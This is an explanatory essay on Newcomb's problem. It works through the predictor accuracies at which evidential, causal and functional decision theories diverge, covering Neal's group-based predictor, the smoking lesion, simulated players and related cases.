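K is the amount of money in the transparent box, and M is the amount in the opaque box when it is full. We assume that the predictor's accuracy, R, is the same for both choices and applies to you whatever else you know about yourself.

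### Where the advice changes

If R = 0.5, the predictor is no more accurate than a coin toss. Your choice is no evidence of what the opaque box contains, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents all take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000.

As R rises, an EDT agent's calculation changes. If she takes one box, she gets M when the predictor is right and nothing when it is wrong. If she takes both, she always gets K, and she also gets M when the predictor is wrong. The two acts are therefore worth

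one box: R × M

both boxes: K + (1 − R) × M

With the usual prizes, this gives:

| R | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both | EDT advice | What CDT says you gain by taking both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | both | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | either | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | one | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | one | $1,000 |
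| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | one | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one | $1,000 |

The last column never changes, because R plays no part in a CDT agent's comparison.

An EDT agent takes one box when R × M is greater than K + (1 − R) × M, which rearranges to

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

The opaque box is full with probability R if you take it alone, and with probability 1 − R if you take both boxes. An EDT agent takes one box when the difference, 2R − 1, multiplied by M is more than K. If M is $1,000,000 and K is $1,000, the two sides are equal at R = 0.5005, where the difference is a tenth of a percentage point.

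The switching point therefore depends on the prizes. Neal points out that some philosophers make M only ten times K, which moves the switching point to 0.55. If the transparent box held $900,000, the switching point would be 0.95. If both boxes could hold the same amount, no predictor would be accurate enough to make an EDT agent take only one box.

People found the figure of 0.5005 long before the LessWrong thread. Martin Gardner described Newcomb's problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and received so many letters that he asked Nozick to respond to them. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) records that of the first 148 readers who tried to solve it, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Many of the one-boxers had done the calculation above and said they would take one box as long as the predictor's accuracy was at least 0.5005, and Nozick noted that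 they saw no problem at all.

He also pointed out that they were treating every dollar as equally valuable, and that the cutoff would otherwise be different. That's true, but the difference is small. If you have $10,000 in savings and your utility is the logarithm of your total wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less as you get richer, the cutoff is about 0.505, which is still barely better than guessing.

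One of Gardner's readers, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how much they value money. Nozick replied that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem needn't disagree about ordinary gambles. The arithmetic supports him. When R = 0.99, an EDT agent would take both boxes only if $1,000 were worth about 99% as much to her as $1,000,000. She would then prefer a certain $1,000 to a 98% chance of $1,000,000, and few two-boxers would make that choice.

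### 721 nanobits

Someone in the 2010 thread restated the switching point in terms of information, saying that taking one box is best whenever the predictor has more than 721 nanobits (billionths of a bit) of information about your decision theory. They asked whether it is true that people never know that much about each other.

A bit is the amount you learn from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. If you are equally likely to take one box or two, a prediction with accuracy R carries

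1 + R log₂ R + (1 − R) log₂(1 − R)

bits about your choice. This is 0 when R = 0.5 and 1 when R = 1. At R = 0.5005 it is 0.000000721, which is where the 721 nanobits come from. The number is so small partly because information falls with the square of the predictor's advantage over guessing, so a predictor with half the advantage has only about a quarter of the information. At R = 0.6 the prediction carries about 0.03 bits, or roughly 40,000 times as much as at the switching point.

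This impressed the commenter, who had thought only computer programs could come close to Newcomb's problem. Because the threshold was so low, it seemed even a human might qualify as a fallible version of the superbeing.

A predictor right at the threshold would be useless for an experiment, though, because it would take about four million predictions for an accuracy of 50.05% to stand out from guessing by two standard errors, a common test for ruling out luck. An accuracy of 60% stands out after about 100. The low threshold matters mainly because a predictor with modest skill, which people could confirm in an afternoon, is already far above the accuracy at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

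The 721 nanobits are also information about your choice, which a predictor can have without knowing anything about your decision theory. Suppose it looks only at people's ages, and you have no idea which ages it associates with which choice. If its accuracy is 60%, an EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is evidence that people her age usually do. This evidence gives an FDT agent no reason to take one box unless she thinks people her age choose as they do because they reason as she does. The person in the thread gave timeless decision theory the same switching point as the table gives EDT, which is right only if the predictor gets its accuracy by modelling how people decide.

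### Whether it helps to choose at random

The commenter guessed that the best strategy against a slightly accurate predictor is to randomise, taking one box with some probability and both boxes otherwise. Someone replied that if the predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on how you think, either taking one box for certain or taking both for certain is always at least as good as randomising.

To see why, suppose you take one box with probability q. By EDT's reckoning, the average value is

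q × R × M + (1 − q) × (K + (1 − R) × M)

As q goes from 0 to 1, the expected value moves in a straight line from the value of taking both boxes to the value of taking one, so it is highest at one of the ends. At R = 0.6, for example, tossing a coin is worth $500,500, halfway between $401,000 and $600,000. Mixing doesn't help a CDT agent either, since she expects to lose $1,000 each time she leaves the transparent box.

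The assumption about accuracy matters here, and Neal shows how randomising can break it. Suppose half the players take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which group you are in but can't foresee the outcome of your randomising device, so it predicts the more likely act and is right 80% of the time. If you are in the first group, you can work out that it expected you to take one box, so the million is there whatever your device selects. The predictor will be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both, so the 80% figure no longer helps you compare the two acts.

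Against this predictor, the commenter's guess is right if we judge by policy. Somebody who always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Somebody who takes one box 51% of the time also gets the million every time, plus another $1,000 in the 49% of cases where they take both boxes, for an average of $1,000,490.

Nozick closed this loophole by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to choose at random. Neal finds this unmotivated, and says it would be just as odd to leave the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involved logarithms. He mentions a neater solution from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p if it expects you to take only that box with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so randomising is pointless again and the original disagreement returns.

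### Each theory is continuous

The commenter also proposed testing whether a theory's recommendations change smoothly or jump as a predictor's accuracy rises from 99% towards 100%.

EDT passes this test. Its recommendation switches from two boxes to one at R = 0.5005, but the two acts have equal expected value there, so an agent who gets the switching point slightly wrong loses almost nothing. CDT passes even more easily, because it recommends taking both boxes at every value of R, and the gain it calculates from doing so is always $1,000.

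When the commenter heard about the switching point, they said it was exactly the transition they had wanted to scrutinise. Someone answered that it wasn't especially interesting, since it is just where two expected utilities are equal. That seems right, and it means that the real disagreement begins at a lower accuracy. At R = 0.5002, EDT and CDT agents both take two boxes, but the EDT agent thinks this makes her only $600 better off, while the CDT agent thinks she gains $1,000. If somebody offered each of them $800 to leave the transparent box alone, the EDT agent would accept and the CDT agent would refuse.

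So EDT and CDT diverge as soon as R rises above 0.5. Following the procedure, we look for what changed at that point and find that your choice has become evidence about the contents of the box. The original dispute between EDT and CDT was over whether such evidence should affect your decision.

When CDT runs into trouble depends on what we mean by trouble. If it means that CDT's followers end up poorer on average, trouble starts once R passes 0.5005 and grows steadily. At R = 0.501, one-boxers average $501,000 and two-boxers average $500,000. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, thought this was the wrong comparison. In his view, one-boxers calculate how much different groups of people get, when they should calculate how much one person would get from each choice. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this leaves open which probabilities that person should use.

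The defender of one-boxing in the 2010 thread relied on continuity to get from a 75% predictor to a perfect one. A causal theorist can use continuity to reach the opposite conclusion. Everyone takes both boxes at R = 0.5, and making the predictor more accurate never changes what your act causes, so you should go on taking both boxes all the way to R = 1. By the defender's own standards this argument looks better, since it starts from a verdict that nobody disputes, while the verdict at 75% is disputed. But it needs the premise that only the effects of your act matter, and the agreement at R = 0.5 doesn't support that premise, because EDT agents also take both boxes there for different reasons.

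A causal theorist might try to support the premise with a different case, in which a stronger correlation seems to make no difference. Nozick described one in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene that causes it also inclines people towards scholarship. T didn't have the gene. The man would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the disease. He reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S was his father, so he decides to play baseball. Nozick thought everyone would agree that this reasoning is "perfectly wild".

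As with R, we can raise the strength of this correlation, so that choosing the academic life makes it 99% likely that S is the father instead of 51%. If playing baseball still seems wild at 99%, a strong correlation isn't enough to justify an act, and one-boxers need some other difference between the two cases. On FDT, the difference is that the predictor models your reasoning and the gene doesn't. A supporter of EDT could offer the tickle defence, since the man already knows he would prefer to be an academic. Nozick conceded in a note to his 1969 paper that preferring the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it.

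He also warned against putting too much weight on such comparisons. You can't settle a hard case just by finding a similar easy one and challenging people to explain why they would treat the two differently, because whatever makes the hard case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the comparison must therefore explain why the hard case is less clear in a way that doesn't justify a different verdict. The same applies to someone who argues from a predictor with 50% accuracy to one with 99%. The second case is harder because the choice is good evidence about what the box contains, which is also the one-boxer's reason for treating it differently.

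### Near-certainty

In 1969 Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and he called it crucial that the prediction is almost certain to be correct. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take one box at 60%. Philosophers who discuss the problem often assume 90% or 95% accuracy, but Neal points out that their argument that one-boxers win more on average would work just as well at 51%.

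The letters to Gardner give Neal some support, since many of the writers put the threshold at 0.5005. But the writers had chosen to write to a mathematics column, and they were thinking about a predictor they had been told to trust enormously. They might have behaved differently with a real predictor who was wrong two times in five.

If some people take both boxes at 60% accuracy and one box at 99%, neither EDT nor CDT explains why. EDT favours one box by $199,000 even at 60%, and CDT recommends two boxes in both cases. These people may doubt that the 60% figure applies to them, or they may give some weight to both arguments. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick later came to think both arguments have some force, and that he illustrated this by varying the $1,000. Someone who would take both boxes for an extra $1,000 might not do so for an extra $1, though CDT recommends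 two boxes either way. Similarly, a person willing to give up $1,000 might hesitate to give up $900,000, though EDT recommends giving up any amount below $980,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate.

To see what this implies about accuracy, suppose you give EDT's calculation a weight of w and CDT's a weight of 1 − w, and choose the act with the higher weighted total. You then take one box when

w × (2R − 1) × M > K

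If you give the two calculations equal weight, you switch at R = 0.501, almost where an EDT agent does. To take both boxes at 60%, you would have to give EDT's calculation a weight below 0.5%. So if people weighed the arguments like this, Nozick's presumption would be true only if nobody gave EDT's calculation more than a tiny weight. Because the prize is so large, even someone who mostly believes CDT will usually take one box.

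### Certainty

Nozick also considered the case where you *know* that the prediction is correct. It is then natural to reason that you should take one box, because that will get you $1,000,000 and taking both will get you $1,000. This worried him, because he favoured taking both. He asked whether a two-boxer wants to say that the right choice depends on a minute chance of error, and how certainty could undo the argument that the contents are already settled.

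In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one. He grants that doing so is intuitively attractive, but attributes it to a well-documented cognitive illusion. By "infallible" he means that the predictor is certain to be correct as things actually are.

The illusion is probably what psychologists call the certainty effect, since *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* cites research on how certainty affects risk-taking. People tend to care more about raising a chance from 99% to 100% than from 60% to 61%. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. Many people would rather have a million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they would also rather have a 10% chance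 of five million than an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences.

In Newcomb's problem, each percentage point of the predictor's accuracy adds $20,000 to EDT's margin in favour of one box, including the last, which raises the margin from $979,000 to $999,000. CDT's margin in favour of two boxes stays at $1,000. Anyone who takes both boxes at 99.99% accuracy and one box at 100% is therefore following neither theory.

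A better explanation of why certainty seems to matter may be that "the predictor is never wrong" can mean two things. It can mean that the prediction matches the choice the agent actually makes. A CDT agent who takes both boxes can then still say that she would have got nothing by taking one, because the predictor would have been wrong. It can also mean that the prediction would have matched whatever she had chosen. In that case the box would have held a million if she had taken it alone, so she has reason to take one box.

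She can say this and still be certain that the predictor is right, just as you can be sure that a thermometer is showing the correct temperature of a room and also sure that it would have been wrong if you had warmed the bulb with your hand. People who switch to one box at R = 1 may have slipped from being certain that the predictor is right to being certain that it would be right whatever they chose. If so, they have misread the case rather than made a mistake about probabilities.

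If Ahmed is right, a two-boxer can't compromise by taking one box only when the predictor is perfect. She must either take both boxes even then, knowing she will leave with $1,000, or explain why she doesn't take one box when the predictor's accuracy is 99.99%. This is uncomfortable for her, but it doesn't refute CDT, which recommends taking both boxes whether or not the predictor is perfect.

It is also doubtful that anyone could be certain in this way. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis, partly because he can't see how a player could be absolutely sure of facing one. According to Neal, Newcomb didn't insist that the predictor be perfect. Someone on LessWrong imagined an ordinary man who watches each player for a day and has made 300 predictions without a mistake. A standard rule of thumb from Laplace puts the chance that his next prediction is right at 301/302 (about 99.7%).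 A longer record would bring this closer to 100%, but no finite record would reach it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker with a fallible driver

The 2010 claim that 75% accuracy is enough was about Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker. An EDT agent would agree for Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, since 75% is far above the 50.05% above which it one-boxes. In the other two cases, whether 75% is enough depends more on the payoffs.

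In the prisoner's dilemma, let R be the probability that the other player's choice matches yours. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, EDT values cooperating at 2R and defecting at R + 3(1 − R), or 3 − 2R. These are equal when R is 0.75, so an EDT agent would be indifferent at the accuracy that was supposed to justify cooperating.

For the hitchhiker, let V be the value of being rescued, c the driver's fee, and 0 the value of being left in the desert. The driver forecasts correctly whether you will pay with probability R, and takes you to town only if he expects you to. Someone whose policy is to pay gets V − c when the driver reads her correctly, and is left behind otherwise. Someone whose policy is to refuse gets a free ride when the driver misreads her. On average they get

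pay: R × (V − c)

refuse: (1 − R) × V

If the driver guesses at random, refusing is better by c/2. Paying becomes the better policy when

R > V/(2V − c)

If rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you and the fee is $1,000, the switching point is about 0.50025, which is even lower than in Newcomb's problem. But it rises quickly with the fee:

| Fee as a share of the value of rescue | Accuracy above which paying is the better policy |
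| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 66.7% | 75% |
| 90% | 90.9% |

The claim about 75% accuracy therefore holds only if the fee is less than two thirds of what rescue is worth to you. A $1,000 fee is well below that limit when your life is at stake, but a fee of everything you will earn for the next thirty years might not be.

The calculation also assumes that the driver recognises honest and dishonest people equally well. Suppose he recognises 95% of those who would pay but only 55% of those who wouldn't. If he meets equal numbers of each, he is still right 75% of the time. But those who wouldn't pay now get a ride 45% of the time, so paying is the better policy only if the fee is below about 53% of the value of rescue.

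The comparison so far is between policies, but a CDT or EDT agent who has reached town compares paying, which is worth V − c to her, with refusing, which is worth V. Neither value depends on R, so making the driver more accurate never gives either agent a reason to pay. Raising R separated EDT from CDT in Newcomb's problem, but here the two theories agree at every value of R, and only FDT's advice changes.

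This makes the hitchhiker a useful test of FDT at low accuracies as well as high ones. With a fee of $1,000 and a driver who is right 51% of the time, people with a policy of paying average $509,490 and people with a policy of refusing average $490,000. An FDT agent therefore pays, although the driver picks up nearly half of those who would have kept the money. It is much harder to feel that you owe your life to your honesty when the driver is barely better than chance than when he is almost never wrong, but FDT's reason for paying is of the same kind in both cases.

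## Neal's attempt to build Newcomb's problem from ordinary materials

So far the predictor's accuracy has simply been stipulated, with no account of where it comes from. In his paper of August 2026, Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, describes a predictor that a rich and unscrupulous person could set up today. He then moves in small steps from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem, and argues that CDT gives the right advice at each step. This is much the kind of argument that the 2010 commenter asked for, though it defends CDT rather than a new theory.

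### An accuracy that applies to you

Neal's condition that R must not change with what else you know about yourself concerns your own probabilities, and must hold whichever choice you make:

Pr(the prediction is right | your choice and everything else you know) = R

EDT agents decide by their own probabilities, so a predictor's record with other people is useful to them only if they have no reason to think they are different from those people.

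Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story that violates the condition. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. A philosophy graduate student, whose friends scoff at that choice, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Cassandra had asked her only about being a philosophy student.

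Neal points out that the student can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other evidence. An EDT agent in her place would also take both boxes, so the theories don't disagree about this case, even though the story seems meant to make fun of two-boxers.

Neal tries to repair the story by making the chooser a former military intelligence officer who has just started her degree and doesn't know how philosophy students choose. Her choice is then evidence of how they choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, she may doubt that the 99% applies to her, and the condition fails again.

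The condition also answers the objection that a 60% accurate predictor turns the problem into guessing whether you are one of the people it predicts well. You have no basis for that guess if nothing you know bears on it.

### How an ordinary predictor could work

Neal's predictor sorts people into groups instead of reading their minds. Groups differ in almost everything, from skill at backgammon to fondness for popcorn, so they very likely also differ in how often they take one box. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post about a survey of philosophers, gives some evidence of this. Among those who picked a side, about 40% of philosophers overall would take one box, compared with 30% of specialists in decision theory, though only 27 specialists picked a side.

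In one of his examples, the predictor uses two groups. For every 1,000 people, they look like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would take one box | 40 | 110 |
| People who would take both | 760 | 90 |

The obvious method is to predict both boxes for everyone in Group 1 and one box for everyone in Group 2. The predictor is then correct for 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). It can equalise these rates by predicting one box for a random 13.9% of Group 1, which makes it correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

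That is far above the 50.05% at which an EDT agent starts to take one box. With the usual prizes, she takes one box whenever the two figures add up to more than 100.1%, even if they are unequal. Under the obvious method they add up to about 163%.

The predictor also has to find out how each group chooses. Asking people isn't reliable, because they might choose differently with real money in front of them. Neal suggests that the predictor instead deceive a sample of people by telling them it has accuracy R and bribing others to pose as satisfied past players. It then records what the sample does. If the results don't allow an accuracy of R, it tries again with a lower figure. Once the claimed accuracy matches the achievable one, it can run the game honestly, and later players will have good evidence for their true belief about its accuracy. The only figure that works might be 50%, but Neal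 sees little reason to expect this.

More groups should give better predictions, but they require more data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person make over a million groups, too many to sample separately. The predictor could instead fit a statistical model that uses the facts in pairs, and then group people by their estimated probability of taking one box.

Psychologists have come fairly close to running such a game. In 1992 Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. Shafir and Tversky said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who took both. About 65% of the participants took only the second box. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But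 Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. With those prizes, an EDT agent would take only the second box if it thought the predictions were more than 54% accurate.

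### What a player may know

Your choice can be evidence about a prediction based on your group because you don't know how people in your group choose. Your own choice is one more observation of a member of that group, so if you take one box, you should think it more likely that people like you usually take one box.

How well this works depends on what else the player knows. Neal calculates what she should believe if the predictor is 70% accurate overall and she starts with no idea how people in any group choose, except where the table lists different assumptions.

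| What you know | Your probability that the prediction is right |
| --- | --- |
| Your group, and how often the predictor forecasts one box for it | Depends on your choice, which no longer tells you anything about the box |
| How each group chooses and how the predictor treats it, but not which group you are in | Exactly 70% |
| Your group, and that the two groups are the same size | Exactly 70% |
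| Your group, and that the groups contain 80% and 20% of people | About 72% in the larger group, 63% in the smaller |
| Your group (the two are equal in size), and that you have a private trait that 20% of people share | About 56% |

The private trait might be a headache that came on while you were thinking. Players know a vast number of such things about themselves, and Neal considers this the biggest threat to his condition. For example, you might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems unusually clever, and doubt that anyone could have predicted this from your group. The predictor can reduce the risk by not revealing which groups it uses, or by using facts that people don't know about themselves, such as their brain volume.

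His condition is stricter than it needs to be just to make EDT and CDT disagree. In one of his most lopsided examples, a player with definite views about how each group behaves should be 77% confident that the prediction is right if she takes one box, but only 29% confident if she takes both. These figures badly violate the condition, but an EDT agent still values taking one box at $769,000 and taking both at $714,000.

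Neal admits that whether anyone could meet the condition in practice is an empirical question unlikely to be settled. He says his argument requires only that we can easily imagine someone meeting it. So his predictor is realistic, but the player's ignorance is partly idealised. His case still improves on one with a superbeing, because anyone can check how the correlation arises.

### From the smoking lesion to the two boxes

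Causal theorists have long argued that because you should obviously smoke in the smoking lesion, you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Leaving $1,000 behind can't fill the other box, they say, just as abstaining can't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the analogy because they think the agent who does best overall smokes and takes one box. Neal tries to strengthen the analogy by inserting two cases between the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem.

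| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lesion makes people want to smoke | smoke | refrain, or smoke if you notice the urge | smoke |
| The lesion affects how people decide | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| One prediction covers everybody | both boxes | one box | unclear |
| The prediction depends on your group | both boxes | one box | unclear |

In the ordinary smoking lesion, an abstainer could ask a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can reply that they have the lesion through no fault of their own. Nearly everyone accepts this answer, including many supporters of EDT, who argue that once you have noticed your urge to smoke, smoking gives you no further evidence about the lesion (the tickle defence).

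In the next case, the urge to smoke is no longer a source of information. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking and knows that smokers get more cancer, but also knows that smoking isn't the cause, because a randomised trial found no difference in cancer rates between those assigned to smoke and those assigned to abstain. Interviews show that smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires. The remaining explanation is that the lesion affects how people get from beliefs and desires to a decision, perhaps by inclining them towards CDT. An EDT agent abstains, because there is no urge that could reveal the lesion before the decision. CDT still recommends smoking. According to Neal, FDT does too, because changing the output of your decision procedure wouldn't change whether you have the lesion.

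He compares this to noticing that the people you consider rational get cancer more often than those you consider irrational. You probably wouldn't try to avoid cancer by acting irrationally.

Some philosophers would object that the case is impossible. Ahmed argues that a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation. The lesion can't do this by changing their decision rule, because EDT and CDT give them the same advice. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells argued that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion couldn't affect which rule they use. But the long debate over Newcomb's problem suggests that careful people can be wrong for decades about which rule is correct.

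A supporter of EDT can also accept the case and abstain. Neal asks how she would then explain away the intuition that you should smoke in the ordinary version, but the tickle defence already does this. She smokes in the ordinary version because she has noticed her urge, and abstains here because no urge has given her any information. For his argument to work against her, Neal has to show that the right reason to smoke in the ordinary version is causal. He suspects that people do smoke for causal reasons and that the tickle defence is an afterthought. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they are right to reason causally. His proposal to focus the debate on this case, which is simpler than the ones with boxes, seems sensible.

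### One prediction for everybody

In the next case, an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor studies a population, such as the adults of Toronto, and makes one prediction for all of them. If most would take one box, the predictor fills the opaque box for every player; otherwise it leaves the box empty for everyone. You know that either 80% or 20% of people would take one box, but not which.

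Suppose you think these are equally likely, and consider yourself a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, the probability that most people do is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If you take both boxes, the probability that most people take both is also 0.8. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, as she would against an 80% accurate predictor, while a CDT agent takes both.

One-boxers can't point to their wealth here, because if anyone finds the million, everyone does. Two-boxers expect to do badly, but they always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

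A supporter of EDT could answer by comparing populations, such as two towns of the same size. In the first, 80% of people are one-boxers and everybody has a full box. In the second, 20% are one-boxers and everybody has an empty box. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000. Someone who doesn't know which kind of town she lives in might think this is the relevant comparison. A causal theorist will say that taking one box doesn't change which town she lives in.

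### Back to the standard problem

The predictor that uses groups combines these features, because it treats everyone in the same group alike. With the 77% accurate predictor described above, the average winnings are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

In each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers get far more overall only because most of them are in Group 2. If you don't know your group, the probability that you are in Group 2 is 73% if you take one box and 11% if you take both. But your choice doesn't put you in either group, just as smoking doesn't cause the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. I think this is the strongest form of the case for two-boxing against an ordinary predictor, because we can see exactly why one-boxers get more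 money.

Neal gives a similar argument for cases with more complicated causes. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. The predictor is 80% accurate, but you don't know whether it uses library records, church membership or bowling scores. He argues that you would take both boxes if you knew exactly how your choice and the prediction were connected. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which one is real. He thinks people take one box partly because they can't picture so many possible causes, and fall back on what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking".

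Ahmed rejects this step because your choice is evidence about the box before you know the connection but not afterwards, so the same act needn't be rational in both situations. He says assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. Neal's step is a dominance argument, like the student's argument for not studying. It works if such arguments fail only when the act *affects* the unknown facts, but EDT and CDT disagree about whether that is so.

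Neal also argues from a story by the philosopher John Pollock. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene, and you get a rare chance to pay $500 to learn which version you have. You would take both boxes whatever the result, so the test seems a waste of money. Neal thinks that in the corresponding smoking case, someone following EDT would pay for the test and then smoke regardless, which he calls clearly irrational.

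It isn't clear that EDT gives this advice. Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate and paying for the test is no evidence about the agent's gene, so that the box has a 50% chance of being full if she pays. Paying and then taking both boxes is worth $500,500 to an EDT agent, while taking one box without the test is worth $800,000. She would decline the test even if it were free. She would pay only if paying were almost as good a sign of a full box as taking one box is, which might be true if EDT agents were the only people who bought the test. Refusing free information is strange too, so EDT is still open to criticism, though for a different reason.

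Hoefer and colleagues depart from this line of argument for another reason. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even after the ball has gone. On their view, a rational decision has to fit with the person's other psychological states over time, and these states cause both her choice and the prediction. They conclude that she should take one box. Neal objects that people can reconsider an old view and reach a quite different conclusion.

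### Where this leaves FDT

Neal sees a dilemma for FDT. His predictor does not build an accurate model of the agent, unlike the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If FDT recommends taking both boxes for that reason, its followers end up poor and its supporters lose one of their main arguments. If FDT recommends taking one box, an agent must imagine that a different output from her decision procedure would have changed what earlier players did, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

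It may be less extravagant than Neal suggests. Many people reason about Newcomb's problem with the same few simple arguments, so an FDT agent could think that some of the earlier players ran roughly her own procedure. In the impersonal problem, she should take one box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that enough of them did for the procedure's output to decide the majority. But nobody has said how similar two people's reasoning must be to count as the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap, and FDT's recommendation here depends on the answer.

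### When the predictor simulates you

Neal thinks a predictor can't reach near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, by grouping people. Some people's choices depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that predicting these people would require simulating their thoughts and surroundings in detail. Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy.

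Neal assumes *functionalism* about consciousness, roughly the view that anything that carries out the right mental processes is conscious, whatever it is made of. The simulation is then conscious and has thoughts like yours. As you look at the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the real player or the simulation whose choice will determine what goes in the real box.

This changes CDT's advice. If you are the real player, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If these are equally likely, a CDT agent expects one box to be better by

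0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of nearly $999,000, because an EDT agent who takes one box expects the other version of herself to do the same. So CDT and EDT no longer give different recommendations when the predictor is near-perfect, and FDT adds nothing to their answer.

The argument works only if the simulation cares what the real player wins. If the simulation cares only about itself, it has nothing to gain, so a CDT agent should decide as if she were the real player and take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who might be the real player.

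Functionalism is controversial, but a CDT agent doesn't have to be convinced of it. With the usual prizes, she takes one box if the probability that she is the simulation is above about 0.1%. If she knows the predictor runs a simulation, and would have an even chance of being it if functionalism were true, she only needs a credence of about 0.2% in functionalism. This is also a problem for Neal, who sets aside players who merely suspect a simulation. According to CDT, a player facing a modestly accurate predictor should take one box even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that it works by creating a conscious simulation of her.

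High accuracy may not require a simulation. *Newcomb's Problem* suggests that people often have such strong opinions about the boxes that a brain scan could reveal what they will do. A predictor who played only with such people might be almost perfect. But a firm one-boxer usually knows that she is one, and if she also knows that the predictor reads firm opinions, she can work out that the box is full. This puts her in much the same position as the philosophy student on the game show, except that what she learns is good news.

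### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run three and follow the majority. Suppose the real player and all three simulations take one box with probability p. The chance that at least two simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real player wins on average

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it comes to $1,000,000.08, only eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain arises because a single simulation that takes both boxes is outvoted, so a very small chance of taking both costs almost nothing, and sometimes the real player gets the extra $1,000. With just one simulation, randomising would only lose money.

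Neal shows that a player who doesn't know whether she is real or simulated would also choose this probability. He thinks some arguments for one-boxing rest on the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must always make the same choice, and he takes this result to refute that idea.

### A version that he thinks nobody could build

Ahmed describes a variant of Newcomb's problem that seems to turn CDT against itself. The transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 or nothing. After choosing, but before looking, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

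| Plan | Total if it predicted one box | Total if it predicted both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once you have chosen, both CDT and EDT tell you to bet that the prediction was right if R is above 75%. But whatever the prediction was, you would have made $50 more by making the opposite choice and the opposite bet. Causal theorists often tell one-boxers that they could have done better, but here the same is true of people who follow CDT.

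Neal replies that no ordinary predictor could run this game. A CDT agent who tries to choose a whole plan in advance will keep changing her mind, because leaning towards one box makes taking both look better, and vice versa. Her final choice then depends on small accidents of timing that a predictor couldn't learn from her group. He argues that if the predictor instead uses near-perfect simulation, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, which is worth nearly $125.

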